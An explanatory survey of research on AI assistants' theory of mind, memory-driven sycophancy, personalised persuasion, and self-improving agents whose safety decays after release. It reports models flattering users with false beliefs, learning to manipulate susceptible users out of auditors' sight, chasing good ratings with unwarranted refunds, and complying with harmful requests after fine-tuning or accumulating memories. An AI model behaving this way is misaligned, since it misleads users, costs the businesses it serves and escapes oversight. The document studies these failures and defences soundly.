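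Whether understanding its overseers makes a system safer depends on what training rewards. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers training a model to give answers that help a person do well at a task. The model would have to learn how to present information to that person, which could make it more transparent. But because training rewards changes in the person's behaviour, the model could also learn to trick her.

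### What language models infer about people

Garrabrant's proposal would have been easier to try if AI had developed mainly through games and simulations, but language models learn from human writing. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains why this training leads them to model people. In one example story, Linda asks David for a job reference, and David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. To predict the next message in a web forum, it needs some idea of the writer's goals and personality.

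Psychologists test this ability, which they call theory of mind, with false-belief tasks. Usually, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while she is away. Children pass if they understand that she will look where she left it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports his earlier finding that the older GPT-3.5 solved 93% of its tasks, about as well as a nine-year-old. The weaker model seemed to match older children, which suggests that the scores depended heavily on the choice of tasks.

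Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, made small changes to the stories. In one original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. For many of the changed stories, GPT-3.5 still gave the original answer, which suggests that it had recognised a familiar plot rather than worked out what the character knew.

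Both models are now old, and newer tests require a model to use its understanding. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give a simulated character a particular belief. The models could move objects and send characters from room to room, but could not persuade them by talking. To make Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is not, a model might let him see it there, send him out and then move it. Harder goals involved one character's beliefs about another's, or several beliefs at once.

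The researchers used 120 goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. They also asked the models ordinary questions about the same situations, and had 40 people do the practical version. For the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, their counts give these pass rates:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
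| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of the models could usually say what a character would believe but often failed to create that belief. GPT-5 could do both, and was the only model to outperform the human participants. It would have ranked last of the four on a question-and-answer test.

Slater and colleagues found that all the models, like people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. They consider this encouraging, although the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. The models' success also varied more between settings than people's, so the models may rely partly on associations with particular words. The simulated characters always went where a model sent them, and the models had no motive to deceive. The results are evidence that a model can plan around what others believe, but they provide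 little evidence of whether it would choose to mislead an overseer.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested people and language models with games instead of stories, partly because critics argue that a model can pass story tests with shallow shortcuts. In one game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect, so to do well, the player had to consider how its choices would affect the program's next move. GPT-5 did about as well as people over 150 rounds. Most of the other models did worse, but GPT-4.1 reached human level when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

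The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with arbitrary letters replacing the usual names so that models could not rely on patterns from their training text. Players faced three programs, each of which reasoned more deeply about its opponent than the last. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better and outperformed people against all three. The comparison favours GPT-5 somewhat, because people had only three seconds to choose and the model could reason before each move. Sohail and colleagues also caution that a model and a person can make the same choices by different processes. This gives an overseer limited reassurance, because a model that predicts her correctly by an unfamiliar method can still use the prediction.

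The transit example depends on predicting what a human checker will approve of, and models seem less reliable at this than at predicting a program's next move. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback* (2026) compared models' ratings of feedback with those of the learners who received it. Large models rated the feedback too generously when the learner had answered correctly, and some models matched the overall spread of scores but not the finer pattern of what people liked.

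A system's work can look better than it is even if the system lacks an accurate model of people. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers introduced faults into pieces of writing and had models improve them, with or without a user's comments. The versions written without comments fixed the fault less often, but an automated judge consistently preferred them when the larger model wrote them. Because the judge was software, the result doesn't show that people would make the same mistake, but it is a warning for developers who replace human checkers with a model.

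### What remains of the proposal

Very little of the original proposal seems practical for general-purpose assistants. Data filtering can remove documents on a dangerous subject, but people appear in almost all writing. An assistant that could not infer what a customer wants would also be bad at its job. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so the models now in use may well understand people better than these studies found.

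The proposal is more realistic for narrow scientific systems. Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which does valuable work without needing to know how a biologist thinks. Systems can also become very strong at Go by playing against themselves. Hubinger's 11 proposals include a broader version, "STEM AI", which would learn only from abstract science, engineering and mathematics. It would face the difficulty Shah raised, since learning to reason about all of science without human examples is much harder than learning to predict protein shapes.

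*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar-sounding "Scientist AI" with a different limit. It would build theories to explain what it observes and estimate the probability that an answer is correct. It would have no lasting goals and could act only by answering questions. The design would let it understand people, since they are part of the world it studies, but aims to remove any motive to manipulate them. According to the paper, such a system could still become more like an agent, through deliberate changes or by accident.

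A smaller part of the argument still applies to an assistant that understands people well. In the transit example, the audit fails because the system has learned what these particular engineers approve of. Developers can withhold some of that information by reserving reviewers whose ratings never enter its training and by hiding those reviewers' criteria from it. The system may still guess what they approve of from its general knowledge of people, so a stronger protection is to check something that its presentation cannot affect. For example, the refund assistant's manager can compare the refunds the assistant has paid with the broken kettles that have arrived at the warehouse.

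## Does remembering its users make an assistant less reliable?

An assistant's notes on a user may record that she has two children, prefers short answers and believes something untrue about medicine. These notes can make the assistant more useful, but also more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with her even when she is wrong.

### The MIST experiment

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether remembering users makes an assistant less reliable. All four authors work at Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. Their benchmark, MIST, uses 598 existing test questions: 198 on advanced science, 200 on medicine and 200 on moral choices. The moral questions offer two actions, one of them clearly worse, and come from a collection that leaves out controversial norms.

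For each question, a language model invented a plausible misconception and a user who might hold it. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which the user stated the misconception, the assistant politely corrected it, and the user kept believing it. In one example, the user says that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant replies that it pairs with thymine.

The researchers then asked a model the original question under five conditions. It saw no conversation, the full conversation, or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had made from the conversation. They measured sycophancy as:

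Sycophancy = P(y = y* | y⁰ = ŷ)

Here y⁰ is the model's answer without any context, y is the model's answer under the condition being tested, ŷ is the correct answer, and y* is the wrong answer that fits the user's misconception. If a model gets 180 questions right without context and then switches to the user's error on 18 of them, its sycophancy rate is 10%. Questions it got wrong without context don't count, so the measure separates the user's influence from gaps in the model's knowledge.

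GPT-5.2 gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| What the model saw | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral questions | Accuracy, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
| Zep's notes | 3.7% | 18.1% | 78.6% |
| MemOS's notes | 2.6% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| Mem0's notes | 3.5% | 41.2% | 55.7% |

With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on the moral questions. On science and medicine, sycophancy roughly tripled but stayed low. The difference may be because a model can work out a scientific answer, whereas it may treat a moral question as a request for advice that suits the user.

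The other four models showed a similar pattern. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 16.2% to 69.8%. Across the five models, three memory systems and two sets of questions, the rate was higher with notes than with the full conversation in 29 of 30 comparisons, although some of the differences on science were very small. The exception was MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS on science, where the rate fell from 5.7% to 4.9%.

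These rates don't show how often memory misleads people in ordinary use. Every simulated user had a false belief about the exact question that came later, whereas most real notes have nothing to do with the next request. The conversations were also artificial. Human raters judged most of them at least partly realistic, but one or more of four raters chose "very realistic" for only 38% of the science conversations, compared with 96% of real chats.

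### What the notes leave out

Bensal and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the extraction step that produces the notes. The full conversation contains both the misconception and the correction, but the notes tend to include the user's claim and not the assistant's reply. For the moral questions, Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens, per conversation.

They tested this explanation by changing how the simulated assistant and user behaved. When the assistant firmly challenged the misconception instead of agreeing with it, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user then admitted her mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%, as one would expect if Mem0 records mainly what the user says.

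The way software presents the notes also affects sycophancy. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on moral questions averaged 31.2% across the three memory systems, but fell to 20.0% when the researchers presented the same notes as ordinary chat. The full conversation produced a rate of 12.6% with minimal instructions and 21.4% when they labelled it as memories. A model seems to give a statement more weight when told to remember it about the user.

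The researchers tried three repairs, all on Mem0:

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Score on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes drawn from the assistant's messages as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the usual notes, so the improvement did not come from giving the model more text. Even with the best repair, the sycophancy rate was about twice the 6.1% measured in the same set of runs when the model was given the full conversation.

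Both of the more successful repairs have flaws. Bensal and colleagues labelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would read them, which meant a note could record the assistant's correction as the user's own belief. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, and the researchers expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate. They conclude that the problem is how current systems extract memories, not lasting memory itself. Their results support this for a single short conversation, but they did not test a memory store built up over months.

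Accurate memories, by contrast, reduced errors. When the user held the correct view and the assistant agreed, the memory systems led GPT-5.2 to correct 72 to 87% of its wrong answers to the moral questions and 38 to 43% of those to the science questions. However, the model had missed only about ten of the 200 moral questions, and it corrected 72% of those when given only the full conversation, so the memory systems' notes added one or two correct answers at most.

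By the same figures, a capable model has more to lose than to gain from this influence because it makes few errors to begin with. If GPT-5.2 initially answers 190 of 200 moral questions correctly, notes from a user who is always right could fix about nine of its ten errors. Notes from a user who is always wrong would change about 78 of its 190 correct answers to wrong ones, at Mem0's rate of 41.2%. Real users fall between these extremes, and they may ask for help most often on subjects they misunderstand.

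### When the full conversation is no safer

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the full conversation cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on factual questions from 49.1% to 30.6% and raised its sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 44.7%. In MIST, by contrast, the full conversation had almost no effect on GPT-5.2's answers about science.

The models differ greatly in ability, which may explain much of the gap. The conversations also differ. MIST's standard conversation contains an explicit correction, which a model can use if it reads the whole conversation. MemSyco-Bench instead introduces the misleading idea in passing, as something familiar or as a past preference. In one example, a user remembers learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space.

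Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, also found problems that better extraction might not solve. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting false factual claims when it had no memory, and between 38 and 44 with four different memory systems. One of the four was a simple retrieval system that did not build a profile of the user, and it scored no better than the more elaborate ones. The memory systems retrieved notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models also gave retrieved memories, token for token, more than twice as much attention as the question itself. (Attention here is a measure of how strongly each piece of text influences the model's processing.)

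### Personal advice and user profiles

Simulated users make it easy to control what a model remembers, but real people seldom state one clear misconception. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 American students, with an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from an online forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each story ended with some form of "Was I wrong?"

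A model's answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and agreed with the majority of human annotators in 81.5% of a sample. Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short profile that software had distilled from that history. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with profile |
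|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the complete record, as the notes did in MIST. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain some of the increase. GPT 5.1 shows that memory does not have to make a model more agreeable, although that model already excused the user in 41% of its answers without memory.

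Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political issues and had the students rate how closely the answers matched their own views. Chat history affected these ratings only when a model could infer the students' views accurately. A model can therefore flatter a user it has little information about, but it needs to infer the user's politics accurately to adopt their point of view.

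Two later studies measure the effect of the user profile separately from that of other remembered material. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither. The profile lowered scores for resistance to sycophancy by 2.08 points on a five-point scale, and the retrieved conversations lowered them by 0.56. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers they tested reversed too.

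The scale measures how far an answer moves from the impersonal answer towards the user's preferences, not how often the model is wrong. An assistant that recommends a quiet village to a user who likes quiet holidays has moved towards her preference but hasn't made a mistake. On questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, where the user's identity should not affect the answer, the profile reduced accuracy by at most 4.3%.

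*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. It counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised this inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the increase came from information about the user.

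This is a much smaller effect than Jain and colleagues found for profiles in three of their models. They tested only situations in which the user was at fault and wanted to hear otherwise, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a much wider range of claims. The two studies' results also seem to differ for recent OpenAI models, since GPT 5.1 showed no significant change but GPT-5.2 became more agreeable. The test messages may have contributed to this difference, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each one to get a model to agree with a specific user. The student study was also so small that it could have missed an effect of a few points.

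The studies also had conflicting results for unrelated text. Jain and colleagues found that conversations unrelated to the user raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. In the Meta study, 32,000 tokens of unrelated mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by an average of 1.45 points. Technical questions and answers may make a model more critical than general chat does, but neither study tested this.

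The results favour limiting the profile as a first step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving it out when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. Asking the model to decide when to leave it out seems less dependable. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's resistance score from 20.3 to 48.0 out of 100 by having it first consider whether the personal information was necessary, but the model scored 99.5 when it had no personal information.

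### Does knowing a person make an AI more persuasive?

A sycophantic assistant leaves its user with the beliefs she already had. An assistant could also use what it remembers to change her beliefs, which is closer to the manipulation that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. If knowing about their users made models much more persuasive, that would be a strong reason to limit this knowledge.

The largest experiments suggest it adds very little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people a model had tried to persuade with a control group.

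Researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. One gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. Another trained models on earlier conversations together with details such as age, gender and party. The third used a separate model, given the same details, to choose the most persuasive of several replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

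Other methods changed opinions more than personalisation did. A simple instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points. An instruction to offer facts and evidence added another 2.29 points, about five times the effect of personalisation. Choosing replies with a model trained to predict changes of opinion added 2.32 points in open models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Deleting all of a model's information about its users would not remove its main means of persuasion, which is a rapid supply of facts of mixed quality.

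Some smaller studies point the other way. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in a much-cited experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 could beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the same work for an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, but describes the comparison as one with a persuader who lacked personal data. The discrepancy matters because GPT-4 differs from a human debater in many ways besides what it knows about its opponent, so a win over people cannot show how much the information contributed.

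*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) makes the comparison more directly, using appeals for charitable donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant with inaccurate notes about a user might therefore be less persuasive than one with no notes.

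None of these experiments tested an assistant with a year's record of its user. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a single conversation and about as much information as a short questionnaire would collect. A long record might reveal fears, habits and moments of weakness that a questionnaire would not. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for studies that follow people over time and for systematic tests of personalisation. For now, there is better evidence that memory makes assistants too agreeable than that it makes them more persuasive.

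### Limits on conversation length

Developers can also limit how much an assistant learns about someone by ending the conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chat version of its Bing search engine, and users soon published long exchanges in which it insulted them or said it loved them. In response, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, each a question and a reply, and limited each user to 50 turns a day. It said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns per conversation within days, and to 30 by that summer.

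Later assistants allowed much longer conversations, but the problem remained. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. It gave the example of a model that correctly directs a user to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

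OpenAI has since relied mostly on measures other than a fixed cap. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions and can pass sensitive conversations to a model that reasons longer before answering. In October 2025, the company said that in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 remained more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, took a stricter approach. In late 2025, it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chats for them altogether.

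The sycophancy studies give only partial support to a fixed cap. Jain and colleagues excluded 38% of the students' chat histories from their tests of Llama 4 Scout because the model responded to them with nonsense, though it officially supports much longer texts. They also mention a man who came to believe, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. But the Meta study found that a long technical conversation made models slightly less agreeable and weakened the effect of a user profile placed before it. A limit of 30 turns would cut off a long coding session as well as a conversation that was feeding a user's delusion.

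A cap on conversation length also does less if the assistant keeps notes. When Bing cleared a conversation in 2023, the next one started afresh. An assistant with memory can carry the user's claims into the next conversation without the replies that challenged them. In MIST, this kind of memory led to more sycophancy than the full conversation did, so a developer who shortens conversations but keeps the notes could make sycophancy worse.

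## What goes wrong when a system keeps learning after release?

An assistant that learns from the results of its work can carry a mistake with one person over to everyone else, whereas notes about one user mainly affect the answers that user receives. An early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and programmed to learn from the people who talked to it. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

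Some of Tay's offensive posts required no learning. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users got Tay to post offensive text by asking it to repeat what they had written. A frozen model with the same feature would have repeated it too. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive messages itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not disclose the vulnerability, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the messages Tay generated came from what it had learned that day. More recent experiments are easier to interpret because researchers can test the same system before and after it learns.

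### The update loop

Shao and colleagues describe the self-improvement that can lead to misevolution as a loop. After each task, an update rule revises one or more parts of the agent: its weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

A′ = f(A, τ, r), where A = (θ, M, T, W)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did, and r is the feedback, which may come from a user, a test or the agent's own assessment. The new version handles the next task, and the loop repeats. Developers look for the update rule that gives the highest total score over n tasks:

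u(τ₁, r₁) + u(τ₂, r₂) + … + u(τₙ, rₙ)

The score u usually measures performance, such as problems solved or ratings earned. Unless the developer adds a penalty for harm, an update that makes the agent slightly more successful and much less careful counts as an improvement.

Suppose a customer demands that the note-keeping refund assistant give him his money back for a kettle he admits he dropped. The shop's policy doesn't cover this, but he insists until the assistant refunds him. He leaves five stars, and the software files the exchange as a success. The next day, another customer asks when her toaster will arrive. The software searches for similar cases and puts several into the context window, including the kettle refund. The assistant apologises for the delay and offers her a refund, although she only wanted a delivery date. She leaves five stars too. The memory now holds two successes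 of this kind, so the next search is more likely to find one.

Both ratings are honest, and the assistant has correctly learned that customers like refunds. Its mistake is to pursue good ratings at the shop's expense. Shao and colleagues call this "deployment-time reward hacking": following a shortcut that has earned good feedback but works against the user or the business.

The assistant can also build the same habit into its tools and workflow. It might write itself a tool that pays a refund in one step, then use it when it should have checked the receipt first. It might also drop the receipt check from its workflow, because customers who don't have to find a receipt leave better ratings.

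### What happened when agents learned from experience

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of memory on a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then put these strategies in its context window and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had the strategies to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

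The weights had not changed, and the strategies came from ordinary programming work. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without questioning it. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%. Another possible cause is that a context window full of coding advice leads the agent to treat any request as a coding task, whatever the advice says.

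A second experiment tested the refund problem more directly. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and feedback, then a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had received good feedback from earlier patients. The new patient had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

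Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked before over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often. None of the seven models tested did so without memory, so the histories in memory caused the failures. Reminding the models to treat memories only as references reduced the average failure rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

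The researchers also let a customer service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated rounds and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

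Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on programming problems the models had set themselves, and tested their safety every ten steps. Their safety declined steadily, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that operates a computer, before and after it trained on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. Before the training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites.

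A manager who tests the refund assistant every month has a reasonable chance of noticing a slow decline, but a sudden failure the day after a test could affect a month's worth of customers.

Agents also created risks by making and changing their tools and workflows. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and reuse it in a more sensitive one. Across eight models, the second job ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool removed names and phone numbers but left ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

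The workflow experiment started with an agent that answered programming requests in a single step. After 20 rounds of automatic improvement, it made three attempts at each request and chose among them. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because it tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which was sometimes the most harmful. Making three attempts looks harmless, so a person reviewing the new workflow could easily have approved it.

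### How far the results apply

The 40 cases show what models do when their memory already contains a misleading pattern, but not how often such patterns arise in real use, because the researchers wrote the histories to contain them. A real shop's records would include refunds that the manager later criticised and refusals that customers accepted. The 100-round simulation is closer to real use because the agent collected its own experiences. But it followed only one agent and tested it on just ten requests at a time, so each request changed the result by 10 percentage points.

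In a follow-up from February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran 40 cases of the same design on 11 newer models. Averaging their results across the models gives these rates of unsafe answers:

| Field | No memory | With misleading history | With history and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
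| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Newer models were not generally safer. In customer service, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in 90 to 100% of cases. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without a history. A model can evidently use a memory without following its bad examples, but the study does not explain why this model differed.

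The warning's effect varied widely, which the averages don't show. It cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers in sales from 100% to 0%, but the rate in customer service stayed at 100%. Two other models did worse in sales after the warning.

The sales results also differ from those of the first study. Ten of the newer models gave unsafe answers in 40 to 80% of sales cases even without a history, whereas the earlier models gave none. The newer models may push harder for a sale, or the scoring may have changed, since Shao and colleagues had both a language model and a person judge the answers, while Liu and colleagues used only a language model. Either way, memory explains only part of the problem in sales, but nearly all of it in customer service and medicine. The two studies also come from the same laboratory and share several authors, so an independent group still needs to confirm the effect.

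Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted bad examples, but it still made unsafe choices with tools. It reused a tool unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of software projects that contained hidden malicious code. A reminder to check for danger cut its acceptance of malicious projects to 3%, but had almost no effect on some other models.

Liu and colleagues had a more reassuring result from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They let agents interact there for 48 hours and change their own memories and core instructions, then tested how well the agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in web pages. They concluded that this experience may not have made the agents less safe. Two days is short, but the result suggests that an agent's memory can change a good deal without making the agent easier to attack.

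### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also use people's reactions to change a model's weights. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. The models behaved acceptably with other users, which made the manipulation hard to detect. If one user in 50 is susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance ((49/50)⁵⁰) of seeing none that involve a susceptible user.

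A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The model learned from these ratings only through updates, since its weights were frozen in between, but OpenAI's tests before release still had not stopped this one.

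Liu and colleagues list biased user feedback among the things that can make a model dishonest more generally. In their experiments, models became dishonest in other subjects when only 1 to 5% of the training examples were flawed. Reducing the share of flawed examples helped only slightly. A developer who trains on millions of users' reactions would struggle to keep the share of misleading ones below 1%.

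The risk probably depends on whether users can check the system's answers. Cursor trains its coding model on programmers' reactions, and a programmer soon finds out whether the code runs. Someone who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister has no similar test, and may give the best rating to the answer that excuses her. Developers could reduce the risk by training only on feedback about tasks whose results users can check, though a programmer may still approve working code that later fails.

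### Why harmless training can undo safety training

The self-training experiments raise the question of how a model can become less safe by practising something as harmless as programming. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often makes models less safe too. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) investigate which examples cause this.

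Their explanation begins with how developers train a model. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of which has nothing to do with safe behaviour. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Earlier research suggests that further training tends to pull a model back towards its pretrained state. Other research found that a model's safety holds while its weights stay within a certain region and collapses abruptly outside it. Several rounds of harmless training could therefore have little visible effect on safety before one more round causes a sharp decline.

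Bach and colleagues measured how strongly each training example would change the weights, a quantity called the size of its gradient:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ₀)‖

L measures how far the model's answer to question xᵢ is from the desired answer yᵢ, and θ₀ is the model's weights before the new training. G is large when the desired answer is very different from what the model would normally write, which often happens with short-answer questions. An assistant trained to give full, careful explanations needs a large correction to reply with a single word, and that correction may also weaken other behaviors from the same stage of training, including refusals.

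They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on different sets of 3,000 examples drawn from 15,000 harmless ones. Before training, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded. That rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after a random selection, and 5.8% after examples with mid-sized gradients. The large-gradient examples also moved the model's answers closest to those of the pretrained version, as the spring explanation predicts. The more direct evidence that these examples reverse safety training's changes is weaker, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41.

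### Methods that preserve safety training

If safety training fades because the model forgets it, methods designed to prevent forgetting should help. Researchers in continual learning have many such methods, and their results so far are the best evidence against the claim that a system must stop learning after release to stay safe.

Bach and colleagues skip the training examples with the largest gradients. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks in sequence, including mathematics and medical questions, and averaged the results over the four stages. With standard training, 36.7% of harmful requests succeeded. Training on a random fifth of the examples reduced this only to 31.1%, while training on the fifth with middling gradients reduced it to 10.2% with no loss of performance on the tasks. The improvement therefore came mainly from the choice of examples rather than from using fewer of them.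 On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the same method reduced the rate from 44.2% to 18.3%. The method needs no collection of safety examples but requires 51% more computation.

*Unforgotten Safety* compares methods that protect earlier training more directly. The researchers first taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on 5,000 harmless mathematics problems:

| Training method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Mathematics problems solved |
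|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Limit changes to the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| Keep the model's internal activity close to that of the safe model | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Rehearse stored safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |

The rehearsal method, Dark Experience Replay, keeps a small collection of harmful requests together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. During the new training, it minimises:

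Loss = (error on the new task) + λ × (average squared difference from the stored scores)

The first term trains the model on mathematics. The second penalises it for answering a harmful request differently from before, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The stored scores hold more information than the refusals alone because they also record how strongly the safe model favoured each word over the alternatives. The method used 250 stored examples and still worked well with 50.

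It also worked when a tenth of the new training examples were harmful. Harmful requests then succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% under standard fine-tuning. However, the model refused 14.4% of requests that only sounded dangerous, up from 1.3% under standard fine-tuning. Keeping the model's internal activity close to that of the safe model caused fewer unnecessary refusals (3.0%), but 55.6% of harmful requests succeeded when a fifth of the examples were harmful.

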